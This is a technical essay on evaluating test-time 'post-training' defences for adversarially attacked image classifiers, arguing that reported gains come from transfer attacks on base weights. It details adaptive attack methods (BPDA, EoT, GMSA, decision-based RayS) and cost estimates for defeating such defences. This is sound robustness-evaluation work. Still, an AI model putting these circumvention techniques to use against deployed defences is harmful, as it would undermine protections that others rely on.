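Tian and colleagues also tested the effect of removing a confusing class. Their network classified 200 of the attacked cat images in the test set as dogs. They removed all dogs from the training data, retrained the network and attacked the same images again. This time, removing dogs was enough for 119 of the 200 (about 60%) to keep the correct label, while the other 81 were still misclassified. But the researchers knew that "dog" was wrong. A defender who doesn't know which candidate is wrong has to keep both, and so fine-tunes on the same distinction that caused the error.

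Shifting the boundary between two such classes mostly replaces errors on one class with errors on the other. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues used TRADES and reduced the weight of its robustness penalty for dogs from 6 to 0.5. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of cats and dogs has to make the network better at telling them apart, because favouring either class would add about as many errors as it removed.

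A perfect classifier would not need the two candidate classes. The defender computes them from the submitted image and the base model, so they add no information about the correct label beyond what the image already contains. Any benefit must come from making the problem easier for an imperfect network to learn.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, make it possible to check how far the best classifier could get. They consider a finite set of images and look for groups of images from different classes that an attacker could turn into one and the same image. No classifier can tell the members of such a group apart after the attack. If $p_v$ is the probability that image $v$ comes up and $q_v$ the probability that the classifier gets it right under attack, the best achievable accuracy is

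$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \geq 0 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{v \in e} q_v \leq 1 \ \text{ for every such group } e .$$

Suppose an attacker could turn three equally likely photographs, one each of a deer, a frog and a bird, into the same image. The classifier's probabilities of answering "deer", "frog" and "bird" for that image add up to at most 1, so its best possible accuracy is one third.

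Suppose the classifier receives a list of two classes, one of them correct. Only the constraints on pairs of images remain, and the best accuracy rises to one half. Dai and colleagues call such a list "side information". It helps in this example because the three images all meet at one point, which is also where the neighbour search can go wrong.

On CIFAR-10 training images, however, such a list made almost no difference to the best achievable accuracy, at least for small perturbations. At an $\ell_2$ distance of 3, adding the roughly 3 million groups of three images and 10 million groups of four to the constraints left the computed bound unchanged. This holds when the attacker can choose the list after seeing the image. The problem looks much easier if the attacker must choose it from the class alone. Results for separate two-class problems can therefore make the full problem seem easier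 than it is.

Dai and colleagues report that the lowest achievable error on CIFAR-10 training images is zero at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2. Yan and Ng's attacker stays within that limit, because changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74. A perfect classifier could therefore label every training image correctly under their attack without knowing the candidate classes. The result doesn't cover new images, to which a network has to generalise.

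Real networks fall far short of this limit. Dai and colleagues trained a large network with TRADES to separate planes, birds and ships, using 1,000 images of each. At a perturbation size where the best achievable error was close to zero, the network's error did not fall much below 60%, even on its training images. Earlier work on two-class problems had found much smaller gaps between actual and best achievable error, so Dai and colleagues infer that current methods have more trouble fitting the training data when there are more classes. This offers some support for the two-class premise, since it is consistent with the idea that a real network benefits from having fewer classes to choose from, even though a perfect one would not.

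Turning that benefit into better accuracy on the ten-class task is harder. Qian and colleagues trained ten binary networks, each to recognise one class, and predicted the class whose network gave the highest score. They designed several attacks for the combination and reported results for the strongest. With an 18-layer network, a bound of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% for a single ten-class network to 44.4%. With a smaller network, it rose by 3.3 points. They also combined networks that each separate one pair of classes, which is closer to post-training, but clean accuracy dropped sharply.

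The combination looked much more robust when the attack was computed on a different model. Qian and colleagues computed perturbations on the ten-class network and tested the altered images on the ten binary networks, which classified 63.5% of them correctly, compared with 44.8% under the strongest direct attack. This difference of almost 19 points is slightly larger than the whole gain from post-training. The binary networks were trained separately from the ten-class one, so they probably differed from it more than a fine-tuned network differs from its base model. Even so, computing an attack on the wrong weights can make a small improvement in robustness look large.

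## What "white-box" means when the model changes after the attack

Yan and Ng call their attack white-box, which is accurate for the base model because the attacker computes each perturbation with full access to its weights. But they test the post-trained network on the same perturbed images, and the attacker can't respond to the new weights. This makes it a transfer attack against the post-trained network, which gives the final answer. The 64.5% accuracy after post-training was therefore measured under a transfer attack, whereas the base model's 46.8% was measured under a white-box attack.

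### Three attackers

For a defence that adapts, the term "white-box" is ambiguous, because an attacker may know some parts of the defence and not others. Three cases matter here:

- A **base-only attacker** knows the base model's architecture and weights, and computes the perturbation as if that model were going to answer.
- An **informed attacker** also knows the adaptation procedure and can run it on any number of candidate images before submitting one.
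- An **omniscient attacker** also knows the random choices that the defender will make, such as which training images post-training will use.

A white-box attacker normally knows how the defence works, so the base-only attacker doesn't count as one. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) define full white-box access in line with the informed attacker. This attacker knows about the test-time optimisation and has the weights of the classifier and any auxiliary networks, but doesn't know the state of the random number generator. Croce and colleagues sometimes also fix the random seed to find out whether a defence depends on its optimisation or its randomness.

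They did this for a defence by Mao and colleagues, which alters each image before classification without changing the classifier's weights. Without the defence, the base model had a robust accuracy of 59.4%.

| Attacker | Robust accuracy with the defence | Difference from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 63.9% | +4.5 points |
| Informed | 58.4% | −1.0 point |
| Omniscient | 56.4% | −3.0 points |

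The same defence looks helpful or slightly harmful depending on what the attacker knows. Croce and colleagues had to use batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence, but their transfer result still matched the one Mao and colleagues published. For post-training, Yan and Ng report only the equivalent of the table's first row.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) labels such tests more carefully. It presents SAFER, an add-on for test-time adaptation methods, and describes its attacks as black-box transfer attacks. The attacker computes the perturbations in advance on an independent network and never uses the deployed network's gradients. Accuracy was almost the same under PGD and AutoAttack (73.10% and 73.31%). According to the paper, this is expected under transfer attacks because SAFER combines several altered versions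 of each image and suppresses those that the perturbation has corrupted, largely regardless of how the attacker computed it. Using a stronger attack algorithm does not give a base-only attacker knowledge of the defence. The paper describes defending against an attacker who has that knowledge as an open challenge.

### The advantage of moving last

Yan and Ng regard the usual setup as unfair to the defender, because the attacker can study a finished network that cannot adapt to the image it receives. Post-training lets the network adapt. They expect this to make the final weights look random to the attacker and to let fine-tuning concentrate on one image instead of the average image.

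A general result about the order of moves seems to support them. Let $\ell(w,\delta)$ be the loss on one image, given its correct label, when the defender uses weights $w$ and the attacker adds the perturbation $\delta$. Then

$$\max_\delta \min_w \ell(w,\delta) \;\leq\; \min_w \max_\delta \ell(w,\delta).$$

On the left, the attacker moves first and the defender replies with the best weights for that perturbation. On the right, the defender commits to weights and the attacker replies. For any particular weights $w_0$ and perturbation $\delta_0$,

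$$\min_w \ell(w,\delta_0) \;\leq\; \ell(w_0,\delta_0) \;\leq\; \max_\delta \ell(w_0,\delta).$$

This holds for every $w_0$ and $\delta_0$, including the $\delta_0$ that maximizes the left end and the $w_0$ that minimizes the right end. So a defender who replies perfectly never does worse by moving last.

Choosing a network after seeing the perturbation can also help a great deal. Suppose only two perturbations are possible, and network A resists only the first while network B resists only the second. A defender who commits to either network in advance loses every time, but one who sees the perturbation first can always pick the network that resists it.

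The argument requires the attacker to commit to an image before the defender chooses the weights. Post-training meets this condition because it begins only when the image arrives.

It also requires the defender to find the weights that minimise the loss on that image, which can't be done without the correct label. In the two-network example, the defender has to recognise which perturbation the attacker used. *Machine vs Machine* (2017), which treats attack and defence as a game, calls it unrealistic for the defender to know the attack and uses that case only as a lower bound on the defender's risk.

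Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* that the inequality guarantees little. They prove a version of it for whole test sets, then point out that if the available models are flexible enough to fit any labels, the left side is always zero, because some network labels all the images correctly whatever the attacker submits. For a single photograph of a cat, a network that outputs "cat" for every image is enough. They conclude that the value of this game does not show whether a good defence exists, because a real defender has no labels for the test images. Post-training instead minimises the loss on training images from two classes, in the hope that the result carries over to the submitted image.

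Finally, the attacker on the left side of the inequality anticipates the reply and chooses the perturbation that does the most harm after the defender has adapted. Yan and Ng's attacker chooses the one that does the most harm to the base model. Write $\theta_0$ for the base weights and $\theta(x')$ for the weights after post-training on $x'$. Their attacker looks for

$$\delta_0 = \arg\max_\delta \ell(\theta_0,\delta),$$

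and the defender's loss is then

$$\ell(\theta(x+\delta_0),\,\delta_0) \;\leq\; \max_\delta \ell(\theta(x+\delta),\,\delta).$$

The reported accuracy reflects the left side, while an informed attacker aims for the right side. Because post-training is not a perfect reply, the result about the order of moves does not limit how high the right side can go. The right side may exceed the base model's worst loss. A defender can always avoid that by not adapting, but then gains nothing.

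### The whole procedure as one function

There is a more basic objection to the idea that the defender moves last. Suppose post-training made no random choices. The submitted image would then determine the two candidate classes, the weight updates and the answer. Because the defender starts again from the base model each time, the same image would always get the same label. The whole defence would be a fixed function of the image,

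$$g(x') = f_{\theta(x')}(x'),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The fine-tuned weights are only an intermediate result, much like the activations inside an ordinary network. Every classifier computes its answer after the attacker has submitted the image, so in this sense an ordinary network also moves last. An attacker who knows $g$ can look for a perturbation that makes $g$ wrong, just as with any other classifier.

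With ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, if the defender always used the same training images for each of the 45 pairs of classes, the defence would consist of the base model, 45 specialised networks and a rule for choosing among them. The attacker could prepare all 45 networks in advance, and would then need to find one image within the bound for which the rule chooses a network that misclassifies it.

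Testing only with attacks on the base model can miss images that the defended model can be made to misclassify. Suppose perturbation A makes the base model misclassify a photograph, but post-training restores the correct label. Perturbation B leaves the base model's answer correct but triggers post-training that makes it wrong. An attacker who considers only the base model submits A, so the test counts the photograph as a success for the defence. An attacker who also accounts for post-training submits B, and the defended model misclassifies the photograph.

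Post-training may still make the combined function $g$ more robust than the base model. The evidence that networks separate fewer classes more robustly gives some reason to hope so. But the improvement would have to come from $g$ being a better classifier, and measuring it requires attacking $g$.

Such an attack may be difficult. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes two obstacles. The adaptation is itself an optimisation, so the attacker can't easily compute a gradient through it. And each time the attacker changes the image, the network they are trying to fool changes too. If an attack fails for these reasons, the defence would seem more robust than it is, just as an ordinary network does when tested with a weak attack.

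A theorem in the earlier paper by Chen and colleagues might seem to answer the objection. It uses the two overlapping clouds of points that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, with a training set too small for robust classification. In some versions of the problem, any classifier fixed before the test has an expected error of at least 49.5% under attack, while a defender who adapts to the single test point can reduce the error to 1%.

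Like post-training, the adaptive method uses training data to choose between two candidate labels. The defender sets aside part of the training data and trains a linear classifier on the rest. When the test point arrives, the defender makes two adjusted versions of this classifier, one that firmly labels the point +1 and one that firmly labels it −1. The defender then tests both versions on the held-out data and adopts the label of the version that makes fewer errors.

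Given the training data, however, this method is also a fixed function of the test point. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to any learning algorithm, so it should apply here too, and an informed attacker should be able to push the error back up to almost one half. The two results seem compatible only if the attacker does not use the data set aside. The proof in effect assumes this by treating those data as independent of the attacked point, even though the paper's threat model gives the attacker the whole training set. An attacker who knows the data could look for a perturbation that makes the wrong version do better on them. The theorem therefore appears to show the value of data that the attacker has not seen, whereas the CIFAR-10 training images are public.

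### Stored state, batches and private randomness

The objection applies fully to a defence that is deterministic, handles one image at a time and keeps no information from earlier images. Chen and colleagues' threat model, a formal statement of what the attacker and defender each know and do, shows what changes when a defence lacks one of these properties.

In its simplest form, the game has one round:

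1. The defender trains a base model on the training set.
2. The attacker receives the base model, the training set, the adaptation procedure and a set of clean test images with their labels. The attacker perturbs the images within the agreed bound and submits them without the labels.
3. The defender adapts the model to the submitted images and classifies them.
4. A referee scores the adapted model on those images only.

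The attacker in this setting is informed. Chen and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if it explicitly uses the adaptation procedure. By that standard, Yan and Ng's attack is non-adaptive.

When the game has several rounds and the defender carries **state** from one to the next, its prediction depends on earlier images as well as the current one. An attacker who has not seen the earlier images, or who doesn't know the random choices made along the way, cannot reconstruct the current weights. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish games in which the defender's state leaks to the attacker from games in which it stays secret.

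Even an attack that uses leaked weights may not be adaptive. Runtime masking and cleansing, a defence that fine-tunes the network on the training examples nearest to each image, keeps the updated weights for the next image. Its evaluation includes an attacker who sees the weights after each round and runs PGD on them. But the defence updates those weights again before it classifies the attacked image, so the attack is computed on an out-of-date network.

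Batching makes the prediction for each image depend on the others in its batch. This can protect an image if the attacker cannot see the rest of the batch. But *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) points out that someone who controls part of a batch can influence the predictions for other inputs in it. An attacker can also collect many images and send them in the order that does the most damage. According to Chen and colleagues, all earlier work kept the images in their natural order, which favours the defender.

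The other images in a batch can also distort an evaluation. The code for Mao and colleagues' defence compares each image with other attacked images from the same batch. When Croce and colleagues replaced those other images with separate ones that the attacker could not see, the defence no longer improved on the base model, even under a transfer attack.

Post-training uses neither stored state nor batches, so it would be a fixed function without **private randomness**, the random choices the defender makes after the attacker has moved. The defender draws the training images at random, and single-step fine-tuning also starts each perturbation at a random point.

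Write $r$ for these choices and $\ell(\delta,r)$ for the loss after post-training. An informed attacker needs a perturbation that works well on average over the possible choices, while an omniscient attacker can pick a different one for each:

$$\max_\delta \mathbb{E}_r\left[\ell(\delta,r)\right] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_\delta \ell(\delta,r)\right].$$

Keeping $r$ secret can help the defender by at most the difference between the two sides. Suppose the defender is equally likely to end up with either of two networks, and each has a single weakness that the other lacks. The omniscient attacker always succeeds, while the informed attacker succeeds half the time. If both networks have the same weakness, secrecy doesn't help the defender.

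Some defences depend heavily on randomness hidden from the attacker. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds random noise to many copies of an image and classifies them all before giving an answer. Chen and colleagues note in their earlier paper that an attacker who knew the noise could easily defeat the method if it used few copies.

Post-training probably gains less from secrecy, because every run starts from the same base weights and an informed attacker can download CIFAR-10, draw other images of the same two classes and run the same updates. The resulting network will not match the defender's exactly, but it may have much the same weaknesses. Yan and Ng claim that the final weights look random to the attacker, but their attacker knows neither the procedure nor which images were drawn, so their robust accuracy figures do not show how much protection comes from hiding each.

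### How much a change of network gains without adaptation

If post-training helps mainly by moving the weights away from the ones under attack, replacing the base model with another network that is no more robust should produce a similar gain. Mądry and colleagues' results provide a rough control. They attacked their adversarially trained network directly, then attacked a second network, trained independently with the same architecture and method, and gave those images to the first. Neither network adapts during the experiment.

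| Dataset | Change of network | Attack on the network that answers | Attack on another version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Independently trained copy | 50.0% | 64.2% | 14.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Post-training, Fast-FGSM model | 46.8% | 64.5% | 17.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Post-training, PGD-trained model | 47.4% | 54.9% | 7.5 points |
| MNIST | Independently trained copy | 93.2% | 96.0% | 2.8 points |
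| MNIST | Post-training, Fast-FGSM model | 92.0% | 94.4% | 2.4 points |
| MNIST | Post-training, PGD-trained model | 95.4% | 96.2% | 0.8 points |

For the post-training rows, the third column gives the base model's accuracy and the fourth gives the best accuracy after post-training on the same images.

On both datasets, switching networks gives about the same gain as the larger of the two from post-training. A defender could publish one of Mądry and colleagues' networks, classify inputs with the other and report 64.2% accuracy against an attacker who studied the published one. The second network would be no more robust than before. Its accuracy would still be 50.0% under the same attack computed on its own weights, and 45.8% with more steps.

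This comparison appears in neither paper. It is an inference from two separate sets of experiments, and their conditions differ. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 for this test, while Yan and Ng used 20 steps of size 3. Mądry and colleagues give no transfer result for 20 steps. On MNIST, the conditions match more closely, because both teams used 40 steps of size 0.01 within a bound of 0.3. Yan and Ng's larger gains also come from a different base model, the Fast-FGSM network.

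The size of the transfer effect also varies a lot with the attack, so the 14.2 points are one example from a wide range. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, moving the attack to the independent copy raised accuracy by 10.9 points under FGSM. Under a 30-step PGD attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss function, it raised accuracy by 31.9 points, from 46.8% to 78.7%. On MNIST, the gain grew from 2.8 to 6.4 points when the attacker used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

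An independently trained copy also has completely different weights, while post-training makes a limited change to the existing ones. An attack on the base model should therefore transfer better to the post-trained network than to an independent one. The change of weights alone may then account for less than 14 points, and part of the gain could be a real improvement in robustness. However, fine-tuning on random training images, with no candidate classes, already produced 11.1 of the 17.7 points, which would be expected if much of the gain came from changing the weights.

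A better control would be to train a second Fast-FGSM network, which takes about 12 minutes, and test it on the images that Yan and Ng's attacker computed on the first. If the second network scored close to 64.5%, reaching the reported accuracy would not require adaptation.

Testing whether post-training improves robustness requires a different experiment, in which the attacker knows about the post-training and targets the whole procedure. The attacker would repeatedly post-train on the current image, using separate random draws, and adjust the image to mislead the resulting networks. The defender would then post-train on the final image with new random draws and classify it. If accuracy stayed well above 46.8% under several strong attacks of this kind, post-training would probably explain the difference. If it fell to about 46.8% or lower, the reported gain would have come from attacking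 the original weights instead of the post-trained ones.

The fixed variant takes 7.75 seconds per image on Yan and Ng's graphics card. Running it once at each of 20 attack steps would take about two and a half minutes per image, or 43 hours for 1,000 images. Averaging over several random draws at each step would multiply that time, but the experiment would still be feasible with a few graphics cards.

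## How to attack a classifier that adapts

An attacker who knows about post-training wants an image that the network will misclassify after adapting to it. Chen and colleagues treat this as a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L_a(\theta^*, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta L_d(\theta, D, x+\delta).$$

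Here $L_a$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise, $L_d$ is the loss the defender's adaptation lowers, and $D$ is the training set. In post-training, $L_d$ is the loss on training images from the two candidate classes.

PGD needs the gradient of $L_a$ with respect to the submitted image $x' = x+\delta$. The image affects the loss directly, as the network's input, and indirectly, by changing the weights:

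$$\frac{dL_a}{dx'} = \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial x'} + \left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x'}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L_a .$$

The direct term is the ordinary gradient of the adapted network with its weights held constant. The indirect term depends on how fine-tuning would have changed each weight if the image had been slightly different. Chen and colleagues know of no theory that gives a smooth approximation to the indirect term.

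Post-training is easier to attack than the general case. In the ordinary variant, the image affects the weights only through the choice of the two classes. If the training images and random starts are held fixed, a change to the image that is too small to alter this pair doesn't change the weights. The indirect term is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the direct term is the true gradient. The gradient doesn't capture the jump in the loss where the pair changes, so the attacker has to explore other pairs separately.

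The fixed variant is harder to attack because its weights also depend on the perturbation from the defender's second attack, which the defender builds from the signs of gradients. A tiny change to the image doesn't change those signs, but a slightly larger one flips some of them, and each flip can change a value in the fixed perturbation by up to 6. A gradient that is correct at one image may therefore be inaccurate at an image one attack step away.

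### Stronger transfer attacks

The easiest way to improve on Yan and Ng's test is to keep attacking the base model but push each image further into a wrong class. Suppose post-training raises the correct class's score by 1 relative to its strongest rival. That is enough to correct the label if the rival led by 0.2, but not if it led by 3.

Chen and colleagues look for the adversarial example that gives some wrong class the highest probability. Maximising that probability directly is difficult, so for one defence they ran PGD 14 times per image on losses built from score differences. Five runs were untargeted and started from different random points, and the other nine each targeted one wrong class. Each run took 100 steps of size 1/255, and they kept the result that was misclassified with the highest confidence.

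Yan and Ng ran PGD only once per image and don't specify whether the updates stopped as soon as the base model misclassified the image. If they did, many of the submitted images lay just across a class boundary, where almost any change to the weights might correct the prediction.

A stronger transfer attack still needs only one post-training run per image, because it crafts the adversarial image on the base model. It also ignores the adaptation, so high accuracy under such an attack would not confirm the claimed gain, although low accuracy would refute it.

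### Gradients through the adaptation

When a defence's updates depend smoothly on the image, the attacker can differentiate through each of them. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the sensitivity of the weights to the image, $J_k = \partial \theta_k / \partial x'$, changes from one update to the next as

$$J_{k+1} = (I - \eta H_k)\,J_k - \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L_d}{\partial \theta\,\partial x'},$$

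where $H_k$ contains the second derivatives of $L_d$ with respect to the weights. The influence of an early update passes through the factor $I - \eta H_k$ at every later one. If that factor is 0.9 in some direction, 50 updates shrink the signal to about 0.5% of its size. If it is 1.1, they enlarge it 117 times.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists such vanishing and exploding gradients among the ways a defence can make gradients useless without making the classifier robust. It also describes "shattered" gradients, which are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical error, and "stochastic" gradients, which vary with the defence's random choices.

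Their method for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence normally to obtain its output, then substitutes a smooth function for the troublesome part when computing the gradient. Suppose a defence cleans an image with a function $g$ before passing it to a classifier $f$, and $g(x)$ stays close to $x$. The attacker can treat $g$ as the identity on the backward pass:

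$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

If cleaning changes a colour value from 100 to 103, the attacker computes the gradient at 103 and applies the step to the original 100. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on the forward pass as well was much less effective, or failed completely.

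The more steps a defence takes, the worse the identity approximates it. To attack one defence that cleans an image repeatedly, Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, which pushes the whole sequence towards misclassification.

If a defence changes the network, the attacker can adapt the network to the current image, then hold the adapted network constant while computing the gradient. Croce and colleagues used this approximation to break a defence that adds corrections to a network's internal activations. Chen and colleagues doubt that BPDA suits defences that learn from test inputs, because their adaptation is much more complex. This objection is weak for ordinary post-training, because holding the weights constant gives the exact gradient until the pair changes.

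### Averaging over random runs

Expectation over transformation (EoT) deals with a defence's random choices by attacking the average loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can run the defence $m$ times with independent random choices $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and use

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_{x'} L_a\left(\theta(x', r_i), x', y\right),$$

with the weights again held constant. For post-training, this means $m$ rounds of fine-tuning at every attack step.

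The number of rounds an attacker needs depends on how much the gradients vary between runs of post-training. For each of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images that had a neighbour class, Yan and Ng ran post-training twice, computed the gradient after each run, and compared the signs. The signs differed for 8.73% of colour values. Yan and Ng present this as an obstacle to attackers, but an attacker can still use one run to correctly predict about 91% of the signs in another.

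If each run independently departs from the usual sign with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Setting this equal to 0.0873 gives a $p$ of about 4.6%, so a majority vote over three runs would be wrong for about 0.6% of values. Real disagreements probably cluster where the gradient is close to zero and a wrong sign does little harm to the attack. Agreement could be lower near a class boundary, where attacks tend to end, but these figures suggest that a few runs per step would be enough.

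Yan and Ng also tested attackers who estimate gradients by querying the classifier. One estimator raises and lowers a colour value by 0.0001 and compares the class probabilities. A second uses only labels. When the estimates were repeated, their signs differed 46% of the time for the first and 58% for the second, both close to chance. Every query triggers new fine-tuning, so the two probabilities that the first estimator compares come from different weights. Dividing their difference by 0.0002 turns a random discrepancy of 0.001 into an error of 5 in the gradient. This noise is a problem for an attacker without the weights, but a white-box attacker can compute the gradient directly.

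Gao, Shumailov and colleagues concluded in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that defences that randomly transform the input are flawed, despite the common belief that randomness at inference makes adversarial examples harder to find.

### Attacks that use only labels

A decision-based attack uses only the classifier's predicted labels. RayS, for example, picks a direction, measures how far the image must move before its predicted label changes, and adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. Decision-based attacks don't need gradients, so if one succeeds on images where a white-box gradient attack fails, the gradients are probably misleading.

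Croce and colleagues gave the query attack RayS 10,000 queries per image. The fixed variant takes 7.75 seconds per query, so the same attack on it would take 21.5 hours per image. Yan and Ng judged query attacks too slow to run on post-training and measured gradient consistency instead.

The ordinary variant can produce only 45 kinds of specialised network, one for each pair of classes, so an attacker could train them all in advance. At 12.78 seconds each, this would take just under ten minutes. Each simulated query would then require only the search for the neighbour class and one pass through the matching network. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a query would take about a tenth of a second on Yan and Ng's graphics card, and 10,000 queries would take roughly 17 minutes.

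### Attacking the networks that an image produces

Because each change to the image also changes the network, the Fixed Point Attack of Chen and colleagues alternates between the two:

1. Attack the current network, starting with the base model.
2. Run the defender's adaptation on the resulting image to get a new network.
3. Record the loss of the new network on that image.
4. Repeat from step 1 with the new network. After the last round, submit the image with the highest recorded loss.

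With a single round, this is a transfer attack from the base model. With more rounds, the attacker hopes to converge on an image that fools the network adapted to it. But an image that fools the latest network may fail against the next one, so the attack can cycle without converging.

Suppose the attacker can choose among perturbations P, Q and R. Each number below is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The attacker needs this number to be positive in the network once it has adapted to the submitted perturbation.

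| Network | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Adapted to P | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Adapted to Q | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Adapted to R | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The Fixed Point Attack begins with perturbation P, which works best on the base model. Once the defender adapts to P, perturbation Q works best, and once the defender adapts to Q, P works best again. The attack alternates between them and never reaches R, the only perturbation that still works after the defender adapts to it.

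The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) follows the same steps but attacks all the networks produced so far, including the base model. If $\theta_0, \dots, \theta_i$ are their weights, the attacker maximises one of two losses:

$$L_{\text{AVG}} = \frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i} L_a(\theta_j, x', y), \qquad L_{\text{MIN}} = \min_{0 \leq j \leq i} L_a(\theta_j, x', y).$$

In the example, both versions also choose P and then Q. In the third round, the averages over the first three networks are about 1.7 for P, 1.3 for Q and 2 for R, and the minimums are −2, −2 and 2. Both versions therefore choose R, which still leads by 1 after the defender adapts to it.

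Chen and colleagues base GMSA on the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between networks. An image that fools the networks adapted to many similar images should also fool the one adapted to itself. The objective behind this idea is

$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{\bar{x} \in N(x')} L_a(\theta(\bar{x}), x', y),$$

where $N(x')$ is a set of images close to $x'$. The defender may adapt to any $\bar{x}$ in that set, so the attacker no longer has to find an image that fits one exact set of weights. GMSA uses the networks from earlier rounds as a convenient sample. They may not represent the final network well, so the attack carries no guarantee.

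The average and minimum losses can favour different images. With three networks, losses of 9, 0 and 0 have a higher average than losses of 2, 2 and 2, but a lower minimum. Maximising the average can therefore produce an image that fools one network badly and the others hardly at all. Maximising the minimum avoids this but is harder, so Chen and colleagues multiply the number of PGD steps by the number of networks. In their tests, the Fixed Point Attack sometimes did as well as GMSA, but against one defence it left accuracy at 54%, while both versions of GMSA reduced it to below 10%.

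### Why AutoAttack can mislead

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the base model already misclassifies it or if no attack succeeds. This doesn't affect the count of the base model's errors, but it skews the results when researchers use the returned images to test whether attacks transfer to an adaptive defence, because many of those images are clean.

The Fast-FGSM network that Croce and Hein tested misclassified 16.66% of clean images, and AutoAttack failed on another 43.21%. AutoAttack returns both groups unchanged, so about 60% of the images in a transfer test from that network would carry no perturbation. Some of the failed perturbations might have fooled the adapted model, but the test would not include them.

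The other 40% would also be weak tests, because AutoAttack does not try to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label once the label has changed. If a defence kept the 43.21% correct and restored a quarter of the labels that AutoAttack had changed, its measured accuracy would rise by ten points, even if stronger perturbations within the same bound could defeat it.

Croce and colleagues found errors of this size in practice. One defence had 60.9% accuracy on images that AutoAttack had computed on the base model, compared with 53.9% for the base model alone. When they submitted images that maximised the base model's loss, whether or not its predicted label had changed, the defence's accuracy fell to 52.2%. For another defence, changing only which images Auto-PGD returned lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 65.9%.

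Running AutoAttack directly on the full defence is also unreliable. When Chen and colleagues tested one adaptive defence this way, its accuracy was even higher than on adversarial images transferred from the base model.

### What a fair test of post-training needs

Croce and colleagues tested nine adaptive defences and found no single attack that worked best on all of them. They recommend the following steps:

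1. Transfer strong attacks from the base model and other networks, including perturbations that raised the loss without changing the label.
2. Use black-box attacks such as Square Attack and RayS to check that the defence is more robust than its base model.
3. Attack the full defence with a strong gradient method, such as Auto-PGD with several losses and restarts.
4. If the gradients fail, try BPDA with different approximations.
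5. Use EoT for random defences, or fix the random seed at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, which should be stronger than attacks that ignore the adaptation.

The time needed to attack post-training depends mainly on how often the attacker has to fine-tune the network. The table uses Yan and Ng's times for one graphics card and a test of 1,000 images.

| Attack | Post-training runs per image | Fixed variant | Ordinary, single-step variant |
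|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the base model | 1 | 2.2 hours | 3.6 hours |
| GMSA with ten rounds | 10 | 22 hours | 36 hours |
| PGD with new post-training at each of 20 steps | 20 | 43 hours | 71 hours |
| The same PGD attack with EoT over five runs | 100 | 215 hours | 355 hours |
| RayS with 10,000 queries | 10,000 | 2.5 years | 4 years |

These times leave out the attack's gradient steps and, except for the transfer attack, the defender's run on the finished image. GMSA looks like the best attack to try first because it needs half as many post-training runs as the 20-step attack. For the ordinary variant, training the 45 networks in advance would take even less time. Ten random draws would give 450 networks in about 96 minutes, and the attacker could reuse them for every test image.

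The attack also has to exploit the rule for choosing the pair. The attacker could prevent post-training by finding an image that the base model misclassifies and whose label stays the same under the defender's second attack. Wrong labels rarely stayed the same in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but their attacker was not trying to find ones that would. The attacker could also try to keep the correct class out of the pair, or leave it in and fool the specialised network.

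*ATAC* (2025) provides a precedent for targeting a defence's trigger. It presents a test-time defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defence corrects an input when a measured quantity passes a threshold. The paper also develops two attacks against this defence, one of which raises that quantity to activate the correction while using EoT to maximise the loss of the whole procedure. It reports the attacks' running time per image and the resulting accuracy.

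To keep the test fair, the defender should also classify each finished image only once. Suppose the classifier mislabels an image in 10% of random post-training runs. An attacker who submits that image ten times and counts any error as a success will succeed about 65% of the time, even if the perturbation has no effect. Before submitting an image, the attacker should compare several attacks in simulation, because Croce and Hein found that attacks with similar overall success rates can succeed on different images.

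A test on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to check a gain of 17.7 points, but measuring the 3.4 to 6.6 points that seem to come from the neighbour class would take more images. For a fair comparison, the base model should face equally strong attacks on the same images.

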